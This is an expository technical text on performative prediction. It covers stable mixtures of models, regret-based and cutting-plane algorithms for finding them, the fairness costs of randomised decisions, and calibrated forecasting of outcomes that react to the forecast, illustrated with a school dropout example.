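The payoff must be affine in the mixture, and it is, because $\Phi$ is an average over the drawn models. If the institution tosses a coin to choose between two mixtures, the critic's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs under each. The payoff must also be continuous and concave in the rival. This holds if the loss is continuous and convex, since the rival's loss enters with a minus sign. The rival must also come from a closed, bounded and convex set.

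The right-hand side is at most zero because the institution can copy the rival. The left-hand side is therefore at most zero too, and for every $\alpha > 0$ some mixture of finitely many models has a gap below $\alpha$.

In the school example, the order matters if the school cannot randomise. Against any single forecast, the critic can gain at least $\tfrac14$ by naming 0 when everyone graduates and 1 when everyone drops out. The school can remove almost all of this advantage by mixing forecasts just above and just below the cutoff.

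The proof doesn't use continuity of the distribution map. It uses only the data that each drawn model produces, so neighbouring models can produce very different data. The sensitivity can even be infinite and the feedback ratio undefined. By contrast, the proof that a single stable model exists takes limits of sequences of models, so a jump in the data could break it.

The proof relies on people responding to the drawn model. If the teachers instead know only the mixture, and tutor everyone when its average forecast is at least one half, every draw from a given mixture leads to the same outcome. Some fixed forecast fits that outcome perfectly, while the drawn forecasts have an average loss of at least $\tfrac14$, so every mixture has a gap of at least $\tfrac14$. The payoff is then no longer affine, because a small shift in the probabilities can change what happens to every group.

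#### Another proof, and how many models it takes

In *Expected Variational Inequalities*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about the variational inequalities from the hardness proof. They look for a distribution over points that satisfies the inequality on average, rather than a single point that satisfies it. They smooth the problem by replacing the arrow at each point with the average arrow in a small ball around it. The smoothed arrows change continuously, so Brouwer's theorem gives a solution to the smoothed problem. Drawing a point at random from the ball around that solution approximately solves the original problem.

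In the school example, this means drawing a forecast uniformly from a narrow band around one half. A band from 0.49 to 0.51 has a gap of about 0.005. With a fixed cutoff, half the students get tutoring, as they did when the forecast was fixed and the teachers' cutoffs were spread between 0.495 and 0.505.

The school needs only two forecasts. For convex, differentiable losses with bounded slopes, a result of Zhang and colleagues implies that an institution with $d$ parameters needs at most $d+1$ models, whatever accuracy it wants. This bound comes from Carathéodory's theorem, under which any weighted average of points in $d$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. Finding those models may require many more deployments.

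### A gap that approaches zero without reaching it

The existence result shows that the gap can be made smaller than any positive number, but not that it can be zero, and in the school example it cannot. Every forecast has a loss of at least $\tfrac14$ on its own data, and only a forecast of one half has a loss of exactly $\tfrac14$. If a share $q$ of the groups drops out, the best fixed forecast on the pooled data is $q$, with a loss of $q(1-q)$. This loss is at most $\tfrac14$, and equals $\tfrac14$ only when $q = \tfrac12$. A gap of zero would therefore require the school to forecast one half every time and half its groups to drop out, but nobody drops out if the school always forecasts one half.

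Farina and Perdomo prove the same point with a simpler loss, adapting an example by Zhang and colleagues. Let $\theta$ lie between −1 and 1. The data are at $s(\theta) = -1$ if $\theta$ is negative and at $s(\theta) = 1$ otherwise, and the loss is $1 + z\theta$. A deployed model has the loss $1 + |\theta|$ on its own data, because $s(\theta)\theta = |\theta|$. The best rival on the pooled data is at one end of the range and has the loss $1 - |\mathbb{E}\,s(\theta)|$. This gives

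$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}|\theta| + \big|\mathbb{E}\,s(\theta)\big|.$$

The first term is zero only if the institution always deploys 0, but then the data are always at 1 and the second term is 1. Putting equal weight on $-a$ and $a$ makes the second term zero and leaves a gap of $a$, which the institution can make arbitrarily small but not zero.

In both examples, no single model is stable because of what happens exactly at the jump. If the school tossed a coin to decide on tutoring whenever the forecast was exactly one half, half the groups would drop out, and one half would be a stable model. The rule for a single value therefore determines whether exact stability is possible, but it doesn't affect mixtures that avoid that value.

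A school would hardly notice a gap of 0.0001, but achieving it could be difficult because the school would have to use forecasts such as 0.4999 and 0.5001, and the teachers would have to treat them differently. If the teachers rounded forecasts to the nearest whole percent, both would become 50% and every group would get tutoring. The gap would then be about 0.25, the same as for a forecast of one half alone.

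### A nonconvex loss that defeats every mixture

Convexity is harder to give up than exactness. Farina and Perdomo let $\theta$ lie between 0 and 1, put the data at $z = \theta$, and use the loss

$$\ell(z;\theta') = 1 - (z-\theta')^2.$$

This loss is lowest far from the data. Every deployed model sits exactly on its own data and so has the highest possible loss, 1. The stability gap is the largest average squared distance that a rival can put between itself and the deployed models:

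$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mu) = \max_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}(\theta'-\theta)^2.$$

The best rival does at least as well as rivals 0 and 1 do on average. The average squared distance from any $\theta$ to those two is $\tfrac12\big[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\big]$, which is never below $\tfrac14$, so every mixture has a gap of at least $\tfrac14$. Deploying $\tfrac12$ alone gives a gap of exactly $\tfrac14$. Randomising doesn't help here, and equal weight on 0 and 1 gives a larger gap of $\tfrac12$.

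The institution could still copy any single rival that a critic named in advance. However, the order of moves now matters, because the payoff is no longer concave in the rival. A critic who moves first could make the order irrelevant by drawing the rival at random, say 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the institution cannot copy a random rival by deploying one model. With a convex loss, the critic gains nothing from randomizing, because the mean of the possible rivals does at least as well as the draw on any data, and the institution can copy the mean.

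Mixing can reduce the gap for some nonconvex losses. The earlier example, with the loss $y\theta - \theta^2$ and data at $y = \varepsilon\theta$, had no stable model between −1 and 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best single models are −1 and 1, each with a gap of 0.2. A mixture with equal weight on −1 and 1 has a gap of 0.1, the smallest of any mixture.

A bank or a school is unlikely to choose a loss that is lowest far from the data. A more practical reason to care about convexity is that the existence proof does not cover the nonconvex losses of neural networks. This example does not show that neural networks lack stable mixtures, however.

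### How the condition differs from a mixed Nash equilibrium

Anagnostides and colleagues match a single stable model with a Nash equilibrium, because the model is a best reply to the data as they are. They match an optimal model with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and anticipates how the other will respond. The condition for a stable mixture, however, differs from that for a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their actions at random.

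In a mixed Nash equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability must be a best reply to what the others do. In matching pennies, the standard example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both players choose heads and tails with equal probability, the two actions are equally good replies for each player.

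For a mixture of models, the corresponding requirement is that every model in use has the lowest possible loss on the pooled data. If the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere, only one model has the lowest loss. The mixture can then contain only that model, which produces all the pooled data and is therefore stable in the original sense. No mixture meets this stricter requirement in the school example, because no single model is stable there.

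If the requirement only has to hold approximately, the mixture can include forecasts that are not exact best replies. On the pooled data, the forecasts 0.49 and 0.51 each have a loss of 0.2501, against a minimum of 0.25, so they are nearly best replies. Most of their stability gap of 0.0101 comes from the covariance. Each forecast does worse on its own data than on the pooled data, because the outcome moves away from whichever forecast the school draws.

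The difference is larger if the school may use only 0 and 1. With equal weight on both, the two forecasts are equally good on the pooled data, like heads and tails in matching pennies. But the outcome reacts after the draw, as if the opponent could see the first player's coin before choosing. The average loss is 1, while either fixed forecast has a loss of $\tfrac12$ on the pooled data, so the gap is $\tfrac12$. No other mixture of the two has a smaller gap. The existence theorem does not apply, because the set containing only 0 and 1 is not convex.

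A mixture can also be stable when none of its models is a best reply. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which deploying $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, produces data at $\tfrac23\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. The only stable model is 0, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. A mixture that deploys 0 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time has a gap of exactly zero, because its average loss is $\tfrac1{24}$ and the best rival, the model $\tfrac12$, has the same average loss. The mixture is stable even though retraining on the data produced by model 1 would replace that model with $\tfrac23$.

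#### What the rival knows about the draw

The coarse correlated equilibrium in game theory is a closer counterpart. A mediator draws a plan that assigns each player an action. Before seeing the plan, each player must either agree to follow it or commit to one fixed action. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player gains by opting out. The fixed rival in the stability gap corresponds to the fixed action of a player who opts out.

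Zhang and colleagues show that their averaged inequalities give a version of this equilibrium in which the players' gains from opting out sum to at most zero, though an individual player may still gain. According to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025), the averaged inequalities correspond to this version just as ordinary variational inequalities correspond to Nash equilibria.

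The condition becomes stricter if the rival may depend on the draw. Zhang and colleagues prove that if it may depend on the draw in any way, the points in the mixture, each taken alone, must satisfy the original requirement on average. For models, the gap is then the average of the individual models' gaps. In the school example this average is at least $\tfrac14$, because a critic who knows the forecast also knows the outcome.

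Randomisation still works if the rival can only vary smoothly with the draw. If the drawn forecast $\theta$ is either $\tfrac12 - a$ or $\tfrac12 + a$, and the critic may replace it with $1-\theta$, the replacement is slightly closer to the outcome in both cases and lowers the loss by $2a$. With $a = 0.01$, the critic gains 0.02 instead of the 0.01 available from a fixed rival. To gain much more, the critic would have to replace 0.49 with a forecast near 1 and 0.51 with a forecast near 0. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that almost stable distributions exist whenever the replacement can change with the draw no faster than some fixed rate.

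### What a stable mixture offers an institution

An institution with a stable mixture cannot find one fixed model that would have done better on its pooled data. Farina and Perdomo conclude that the Wisconsin education department would have "no incentive to retrain". This is true if the department judges its models on the pooled data. If it judges them only on the latest group, it has as much incentive to retrain as before, and a school that retrained on each group separately would return to its old cycle.

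Because the school chooses the forecast at random, it is also running an experiment on its students. The stability gap does not measure what the school can learn from this experiment. The records of the draws would show that groups with a forecast of 0.51 all graduate and groups with a forecast of 0.49 all drop out, so the school would learn that tutoring works. Someone who wanted to help the students would stop randomising and tutor everyone.

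Stability is not a basis for making that choice, because it concerns only the forecasts' loss on the data they produce. The mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 is stable but leaves half the groups without tutoring, whereas the optimal forecast of one half is not stable but gets them all tutored. The mixture also treats identical groups differently, which a school might find hard to defend to the students who lose the draw.

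A small gap also does not guarantee accurate forecasts. In the school example, the mixture's loss approaches $\tfrac14$, the lowest any forecast can reach, as $a$ shrinks. But in the linear model with data at $1 + 1.5\,\theta$, the stable model, −2, predicts perfectly, while an equal mixture of −1 and 1 has an average loss of 1.25. The mixture still counts as stable because its two models put their data at −0.5 and 2.5, so far apart that even the best fixed model has a loss of 2.25. The gap is therefore −1, well within the definition of stable. Farina and Perdomo leave open under what natural conditions stable solutions would also be optimal.

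An institution that does not want to randomise cannot always deploy the mean of its mixture instead. This fails in the school example, and it can fail even if the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. For example, the mixture of 0 and 1 with data at $\tfrac23\theta$ has a feedback ratio of $\tfrac23$ and a gap of zero. Its mean, 0.75, is not stable because a model of 0.75 produces data at 0.5.

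Farina and Perdomo found a stronger condition that makes the mean safe to use. It replaces the difference in loss between the deployed model and the rival with an estimate from the slope of the loss at the deployed model:

$$\max_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\Big\langle \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta),\;\theta-\theta'\Big\rangle \le \alpha.$$

For a convex loss, the slope is an upper bound on how much the rival could gain, so every mixture that meets this condition is also stable to within $\alpha$. The mixture of 0 and 1 fails it, with a value of $\tfrac14$ instead of zero. If a mixture meets the condition, and the loss is strongly convex and smooth with a feedback ratio of at most 1, the mean of the mixture is also a model stable to within $\alpha$. Above 1, this guarantee no longer holds, and the institution may have to keep drawing its models at random.

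## Algorithms that find a stable mixture

Almost stable mixtures exist for every convex loss on a bounded range, but an institution still has to find which models to mix. It usually doesn't know the distribution map and can learn about it only by deploying models. Farina and Perdomo show that the institution can run an ordinary online learning algorithm and mix all the models it deployed along the way. This takes little computation but many deployments. Their later method chooses each deployment to rule out as many rival models as possible, and often needs far fewer deployments.

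### Regret

In online learning, a learner picks a model $\theta_t$ in each round $t$ and then sees a record $z_t$. **Regret** after $T$ rounds is the amount by which the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta').$$

With a no-regret algorithm, this total grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round approaches zero. The guarantee holds for any data, even if an opponent picks each record after seeing the learner's model. It therefore covers a population that reacts to the deployed model, which is usually less hostile than such an opponent.

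Plain retraining, which uses only the latest data, is not a no-regret algorithm. In the school example with one shared cutoff, it alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 and has a loss of 1 every round. A fixed forecast of one half would have had a loss of $\tfrac14$ on the same outcomes, so regret grows by 0.75 every round.

Regret measures how much worse the learner does than a fixed model on data that the learner's own models produced. The stability gap is based on the same comparison, so low regret leads to a stable mixture.

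### From low regret to a small gap

Suppose an institution runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm for $T$ rounds, collecting one record from each model it deploys. It then forms the uniform mixture, which gives each of the $T$ models the same probability. Farina and Perdomo prove that the expected advantage of any fixed alternative over this mixture is at most $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$.

The proof starts from the rival's advantage on the data of the deployed models:

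$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta_t)-\ell(z;\theta')\big].$$

The institution cannot observe these expectations, because it has only one record $z_t$ from each distribution. Let $V_t$ be the expected difference in loss in round $t$ minus the difference on the observed record. The rival's advantage then splits into two sums:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_t \;+\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\ell(z_t;\theta')\big].$$

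The second sum is at most $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$ by the definition of regret. The first contains only sampling error. Because the algorithm is deterministic, the past records determine the model $\theta_t$, and $z_t$ is then a fresh draw from $D(\theta_t)$. Each $V_t$ therefore has mean zero given the past, which makes the $V_t$ a martingale difference sequence. Their sum also has mean zero, so only the regret term remains after taking expectations.

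Like the existence proof, this argument does not require comparing the data from neighbouring models, so it holds even if the data change abruptly at a cutoff, and no matter how strongly they respond to the model.

The bound applies to a rival chosen before the process begins. A rival chosen afterwards to suit the randomly produced models might do better. For that case, Farina and Perdomo prove a second bound, which holds with high probability but adds a term that shrinks only like $1/\sqrt T$. An institution that runs the process once would need this second bound.

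### Retraining on all past data

Follow-the-leader, the earlier method of retraining on all past data, is the simplest algorithm of this kind. With squared loss and a single forecast, the new forecast is the average of all past outcomes. Suppose the school's first forecast is one half, which counts as high, so everyone gets tutoring and graduates.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
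| Forecast from all past data | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Outcome (1 = drops out) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast from latest data only | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In every odd round after the first, half the past groups have dropped out, so the forecast returns to exactly one half. In an even round $t$, the forecast is $1/(2(t-1))$ below one half, and the group drops out. This gap shrinks as $t$ grows, whereas the forecasts from plain retraining swing across the whole range forever.

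The uniform mixture of the first eight forecasts has a stability gap of 0.141. The gap falls to 0.018 after 100 rounds and to 0.0024 after 1,000. Because the outcomes are deterministic, the gap exactly equals the average regret. The general bound for this loss, $(1+\ln T)/T$, is about three times as large.

The school has to keep drawing from the list, since any one forecast used alone has a gap of at least $\tfrac14$. But giving all the forecasts equal probability makes the gap larger than necessary. An equal mixture of just the last two forecasts, 1/2 and 3/7, has a gap of only 0.038 because it leaves out the poor forecasts from the early rounds.

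Farina and Perdomo's claim that their result explains why common learning methods "prevent runaway feedback loops" needs a qualification, because a limit on the model's parameter can be what stops the runaway. In the linear model with data at $1+1.5\,\theta$ and $\theta$ limited to between −2 and 2, follow-the-leader deploys 0, 1, 1.75 and 2, and then the limit keeps it at 2. Plain retraining also stopped there, and every prediction is wrong by 2. The mixture counts as stable because no permitted model fits those data any better.

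### How quickly the gap shrinks

Follow-the-leader needs a strongly convex loss. With the linear loss $\beta y\theta$ and data at $y=\varepsilon\theta$, an institution that starts at 0.5 jumps to −1, then to 1, then back to −1, because the sum of the past data keeps changing sign. The gap approaches $\beta\varepsilon$ instead of zero. Gradient descent with shrinking steps converges to the stable model at 0.

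The table gives Farina and Perdomo's bounds for three kinds of loss. Here $g$ is the steepest slope of the loss, $w$ is the width of the parameter range and $d$ is the number of parameters. The last column applies each bound to the school example, where $g=2$, $w=1$ and $d=1$.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound after $T$ deployments | Deployments for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent, step $w/(g\sqrt t)$ | $1.5\,gw/\sqrt T$ | 90,000 |
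| Strongly convex | Follow-the-leader, or gradient descent with step $1/(\gamma t)$ | $g^2(1+\ln T)/(2\gamma T)$ | About 760 |
| Exp-concave | Online Newton step | $2(1/c+gw)\,d\,\ln T/T$ | About 7,100 |

These are worst-case figures. Follow-the-leader brings the school's gap down to 0.01 in fewer than 200 rounds.

The third row covers squared loss for linear regression and log loss for logistic regression, two of the most common losses in machine learning. Neither is strongly convex on a single record. If a lender changes its weights without changing one applicant's score, the loss on that applicant stays the same, so the loss is flat in that direction. A loss is exp-concave if $e^{-c\ell}$ is concave for some positive $c$, which requires curvature only in the direction the loss slopes. The online Newton step uses past gradients to set a different step length for each direction.

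The reduction also works for several learners whose models jointly affect the data. An earlier guarantee for such problems requires the square root of the sum of the learners' squared feedback ratios to be below 1. Ten learners with a ratio of 0.4 each don't meet this condition, since the root is 1.26. Farina and Perdomo's result doesn't need it. If every learner runs a no-regret algorithm, the uniform mixture over the rounds is stable for each of them. But the mixture is over whole rounds, so the learners would have to coordinate to draw the same round. Two competing navigation services, for example, would both have to release their models from round 57 on the same day. The guarantee would no longer apply if each drew a round independently.

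When the data depend on the whole history of deployments, low regret still means that no fixed model would have done better on the data that arrived. This standard is weak in a changing world, because one fixed model may do badly throughout. *Partially Performative Prediction* uses a stricter standard, comparing retraining with a stable model that changes over time. If the sensitivity is low enough, the total excess loss is bounded by a multiple of the starting error plus the total distance the stable model moves. The limit on sensitivity is higher if part of the data is never affected by the model, and it doubles if at least half the data is unaffected in every round.

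### Choosing deployments to rule out rivals

A social media platform with plenty of data but few chances to release a model could not carry out thousands of deployments. In their September 2026 paper, Farina and Perdomo use a cutting-plane method that learns more from each deployment and collects a batch of records each time.

From the batch, the institution estimates the average gradient of the loss at the deployed model:

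$$v(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

For a convex loss, another model $\theta'$ can improve on the loss of $\theta$ on these data by at most $\langle v(\theta),\theta-\theta'\rangle$. The hyperplane through $\theta$ perpendicular to $v(\theta)$ therefore splits the models into two sides, and no model on the side that $v(\theta)$ points toward has a lower loss than $\theta$ on these data. The method discards that side, deploys a model near the centre of the remaining region, and repeats. The remaining region contains the models that might still have a lower loss than each deployed model on that deployed model's own data.

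Once the region is small enough, no rival can beat all the deployed models by more than a small margin. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some weighting of the deployed models leaves every rival with at most that margin on average. The institution finds the weights by minimising the largest value over $\theta'$ of

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\langle v(\theta_i),\theta_i-\theta'\rangle,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. This is a convex problem, and solving it takes only the recorded gradients and no further deployments.

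In the school example, the method amounts to halving the range:

| Deployment | Forecast | Outcome | Gradient | Remaining rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1 | −1.25 | 3/8 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 1 | −1.125 | 7/16 to 1/2 |

The best weights are 9/17 on the forecast 1/2, 8/17 on 7/16, and zero on the other two forecasts. The weighted gradients then cancel, so moving a rival forecast in either direction gives no gain, and the stability gap is 0.032. After ten deployments the gap is about 0.0005. Follow-the-leader would need more than 5,000 rounds to reach that level.

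The earlier halving search fails in this example because it looks for a stable model in the remaining region. The cutting-plane method instead builds its answer from the models it has already tested.

#### Why the number of deployments grows like $d\log(1/\alpha)$

Each cut removes at least a roughly fixed fraction of the remaining volume. Halving the region's width in all $d$ directions divides its volume by $2^d$, so it takes a number of cuts proportional to $d$. To bring the gap below $\alpha$, the width has to shrink in proportion to $\alpha$, which takes about $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ halvings. The total number of cuts is therefore on the order of $d\log(1/\alpha)$, up to a factor that grows like $\log d$.

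For a convex loss, each deployment needs a batch on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ records, or 10,000 for $\alpha=0.01$, ignoring constants. For a strongly convex loss, on the order of $1/\alpha$ records is enough.

Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for $\alpha$ below a constant divided by $d$, every algorithm needs a number of deployments at least proportional to the smaller of $1/\alpha^2$ and $d\log(1/\alpha)$ in the worst case. Their proof builds the distribution map from an unknown convex function, so that deploying $\theta$ reveals only the function's value and slope at $\theta$. The mean of any almost stable mixture nearly minimises that function. Finding the mixture therefore takes at least as many deployments as finding the minimum takes evaluations, and a lower bound on the number of evaluations was already known.

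Gradient descent can need fewer deployments than the cutting-plane method when there are many parameters and the target is coarse. For $\alpha=0.01$, gradient descent needs on the order of 10,000 deployments regardless of the number of parameters, if $g$ and $w$ stay fixed. The cutting-plane count exceeds this above roughly 1,500 parameters, again ignoring constants. The lower bound relies on losses without curvature, so strongly convex losses may need fewer deployments.

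Even the smaller number of deployments can be impractical. A linear dropout model with 40 weights would need around 270 deployments for $\alpha=0.01$. In Wisconsin, at least five years passed before a label could affect the training data. Since each deployment depends on the results of the last, the search would take more than a thousand years.

### When one model can replace the mixture

An institution would usually prefer to deploy one model rather than a mixture. It can deploy the mixture's mean instead if the mixture meets the stronger, slope-based condition from the previous section and the feedback ratio $\rho$ is at most 1. The cutting-plane method is designed to meet the slope-based condition, since its weights minimise the slope-based gap.

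Let $\bar\theta$ be the mean of the mixture and $\theta^*$ the model that retraining would choose after deploying $\bar\theta$. If the mixture meets the stronger condition to within $\alpha$, Farina and Perdomo show that

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\theta)\le\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon\beta-\gamma}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

Moving from the drawn models to their mean changes the data, which can raise the gap in proportion to $\varepsilon\beta$. The curvature of the loss lowers the gap in proportion to $\gamma$. If $\rho\le1$, the decrease is at least as large as the increase, and the mean is stable to within $\alpha$.

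The number of deployments the method needs does not depend on $\rho$, so it is useful near the threshold, where plain retraining can take hundreds of rounds. But an institution that plans to use the mean should collect the larger batches even if its loss is strongly convex, because the smaller ones guarantee the slope-based condition only to within a multiple of $\sqrt\alpha$.

Replacing the mixture with its mean fails in the school example. The mixture of 1/2 and 7/16 has a mean of 8/17, or about 0.471. This is below the cutoff, so everyone drops out and the gap rises from 0.032 to 0.28. The condition on $\rho$ does not hold here because the jump at the cutoff makes the sensitivity infinite.

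### The costs of drawing models at random

An institution that keeps its mixture has to maintain every model in it. A uniform mixture from 1,000 rounds of follow-the-leader contains up to 1,000 models, including the worst early ones. The cutting-plane method keeps at most one model per deployment, and often fewer, as in the school example.

The institution must also decide which people share a randomly drawn model. The guarantee holds only if the data depend on the drawn model alone. If a dropout forecast affects only the student it concerns, the school can draw a model for each student separately. A navigation service cannot draw separately for each driver, because congestion depends on the advice that all drivers receive. It would have to use one model for everyone until traffic had adjusted, and then draw again.

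When a model is drawn separately for each decision, the same person may get different decisions on different days, and someone who keeps trying will eventually get the decision they want. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) describes this problem for random classifiers in general. A classifier with a 99% chance of being right on each attempt has a 95% chance of making at least one error in 300 attempts. An institution could keep each person's decisions consistent by permanently assigning them to one model, but Wu and colleagues show that an earlier method of this kind can treat two nearly identical people differently about half the time. Using one random threshold for everybody preserves the similar treatment of similar people, but makes the overall results vary more from draw to draw.

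*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) lists two objections to randomising decisions for fairness. Randomising wastes information the institution has, and some people lose out by chance. Both objections apply to the school, which knows that tutoring works and withholds it from half the groups.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries for allocating scarce resources. Following the philosopher John Broome, they argue that if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving each a chance is fairer than overriding one claim entirely. A stronger claim should bring a better chance, but a weaker one should still count. This argument would support a lottery if the school could afford to tutor only half of its identical groups, but it doesn't support withholding tutoring that the school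 can afford. The weights in a stable mixture also don't reflect anyone's claims, since the method sets them only to reduce the stability gap.

Mixing models need not make an institution less fair between groups. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) shows that a random choice among fair classifiers is also fair by several measures. But this result assumes a fixed population, so an institution would have to check that each model is fair on the data it produces.

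*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes funding agencies that already use partial lotteries, drawing lots among applications of similar quality, partly to save reviewers' time. In some existing designs, a tiny change to one review can replace a guaranteed outcome with a lottery among all applicants. The paper favours designs in which a small change in scores only slightly changes the chance of selection.

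The school could use the same idea and randomise the tutoring instead of the forecast. If it tutors each group with a probability equal to the forecast $\theta$, the expected share of groups that drop out is $1-\theta$, which has no jump, and the single forecast one half is stable. Plain retraining from 0 would still alternate between 0 and 1, but moving halfway to the retrained forecast would reach one half in a single step. Half the groups would still go without tutoring, but the school would need only one model.

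Neither of Farina and Perdomo's papers reports an experiment on real or simulated data, so they leave open whether an institution could reach a small gap in practice, where people take time to react and outcomes arrive late.

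## Random forecasts of an outcome that reacts to the forecast

Economists and statisticians studied the simplest case of performative prediction long before the field had a name. In this case, a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ for an event, people react, and the event happens with probability $f(p)$. The forecast is self-consistent if $f(p)=p$. With squared loss, a self-consistent forecast is the same as a stable model.

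### When a published forecast can come true

Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast invalidates itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, proved that it need not. If the reaction is continuous, a self-consistent forecast exists, because the graph of $f$ must meet the diagonal, as in the earlier argument for a model with one parameter. For example, suppose voters rally to the underdog, so that a candidate forecast to win with probability $p$ has a $0.8-0.5p$ chance of winning. A forecast of 0.533 is then correct, even though raising the forecast lowers the candidate's chance.

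Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that these proofs do not explain how to find the forecast. The forecast is also less certain to exist when it draws on more information. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

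There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true. Retraining from any starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and from any above 0.6 it leads to 0.9.

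If the event's probability jumps from above the forecast to below it as the forecast rises, no self-consistent forecast exists. The school with one shared cutoff is an extreme case, since its forecasts near one half are wrong by about one half. Perdomo uses a milder jump, in which the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5 and one point less likely if it is higher, so every forecast is wrong by one point.

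The school could avoid the problem by publishing two forecasts, one for groups that get tutoring and one for groups that don't. The correct values are 0 and 1, whatever the school then decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that correct forecasts exist whenever the forecaster can condition on variables that separate the forecast from the outcome in this way. But the usual ways of scoring forecasts may still not reward the correct ones.

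### An event that contradicts its forecast

A forecaster with a long record can aim for calibration instead. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, measure miscalibration as the average gap between each announced probability and the frequency of the event when that probability was announced, weighted by how often the forecaster used it.

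No deterministic forecaster can be sure of calibration, a result for which Foster and Hart cite Dawid (1982) and Oakes (1985). The counterexample is an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below one half, which is how dropping out works at the school with one cutoff. Suppose the school starts at 0.3, raises its forecast by 0.1 after a group drops out, and lowers it by 0.1 after a group graduates:

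| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Outcome (1 = drops out) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four groups with a forecast of 0.4 dropped out, and all three with a forecast of 0.5 graduated. The average miscalibration is 0.575. A better rule could not bring it below 0.5, because a group always drops out when its forecast is below 0.5 and graduates otherwise.

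### Drawing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can be calibrated against any sequence of events. This holds even if an opponent controls the events, such as the weather. The opponent may know the full history and the probabilities of the draw, but must choose the weather without seeing the forecast drawn.

Foster and Hart's version of the method is simple enough to work by hand. The forecaster uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a running gap for each one:

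$$G(c) = \text{rainy days with forecast } c \;-\; c\times\text{all days with forecast } c.$$

The gap at 0 is never negative, since it cannot rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the gap at 1 is never positive. So either the gap is zero at some forecast, or it is positive at one forecast and negative at a neighbouring one. In the first case, the forecaster announces the forecast with zero gap. In the second case, the forecaster picks one of the two neighbours at random, with probabilities that make the expected gap zero.

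Suppose it rained on six of the ten days with a forecast of 0.4, and on four of the ten days with a forecast of 0.5. The gaps are $6-4=2$ and $4-5=-1$. The forecaster therefore announces 0.4 with probability one third and 0.5 with probability two thirds. After a forecast $c$ and an outcome $y$, the squared gap at $c$ changes by roughly $2G(c)(y-c)$. If it rains, the expected change is

$$2\left[\tfrac13\cdot 2\cdot 0.6 + \tfrac23\cdot(-1)\cdot 0.5\right] = 0.13.$$

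If it stays dry, the expected change is also 0.13, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. The remaining change comes from the distance between the two forecasts, and a finer grid makes it smaller. With a slight variant of this procedure, Foster and Hart guarantee a long-run miscalibration of at most half the grid spacing, or 0.05 here.

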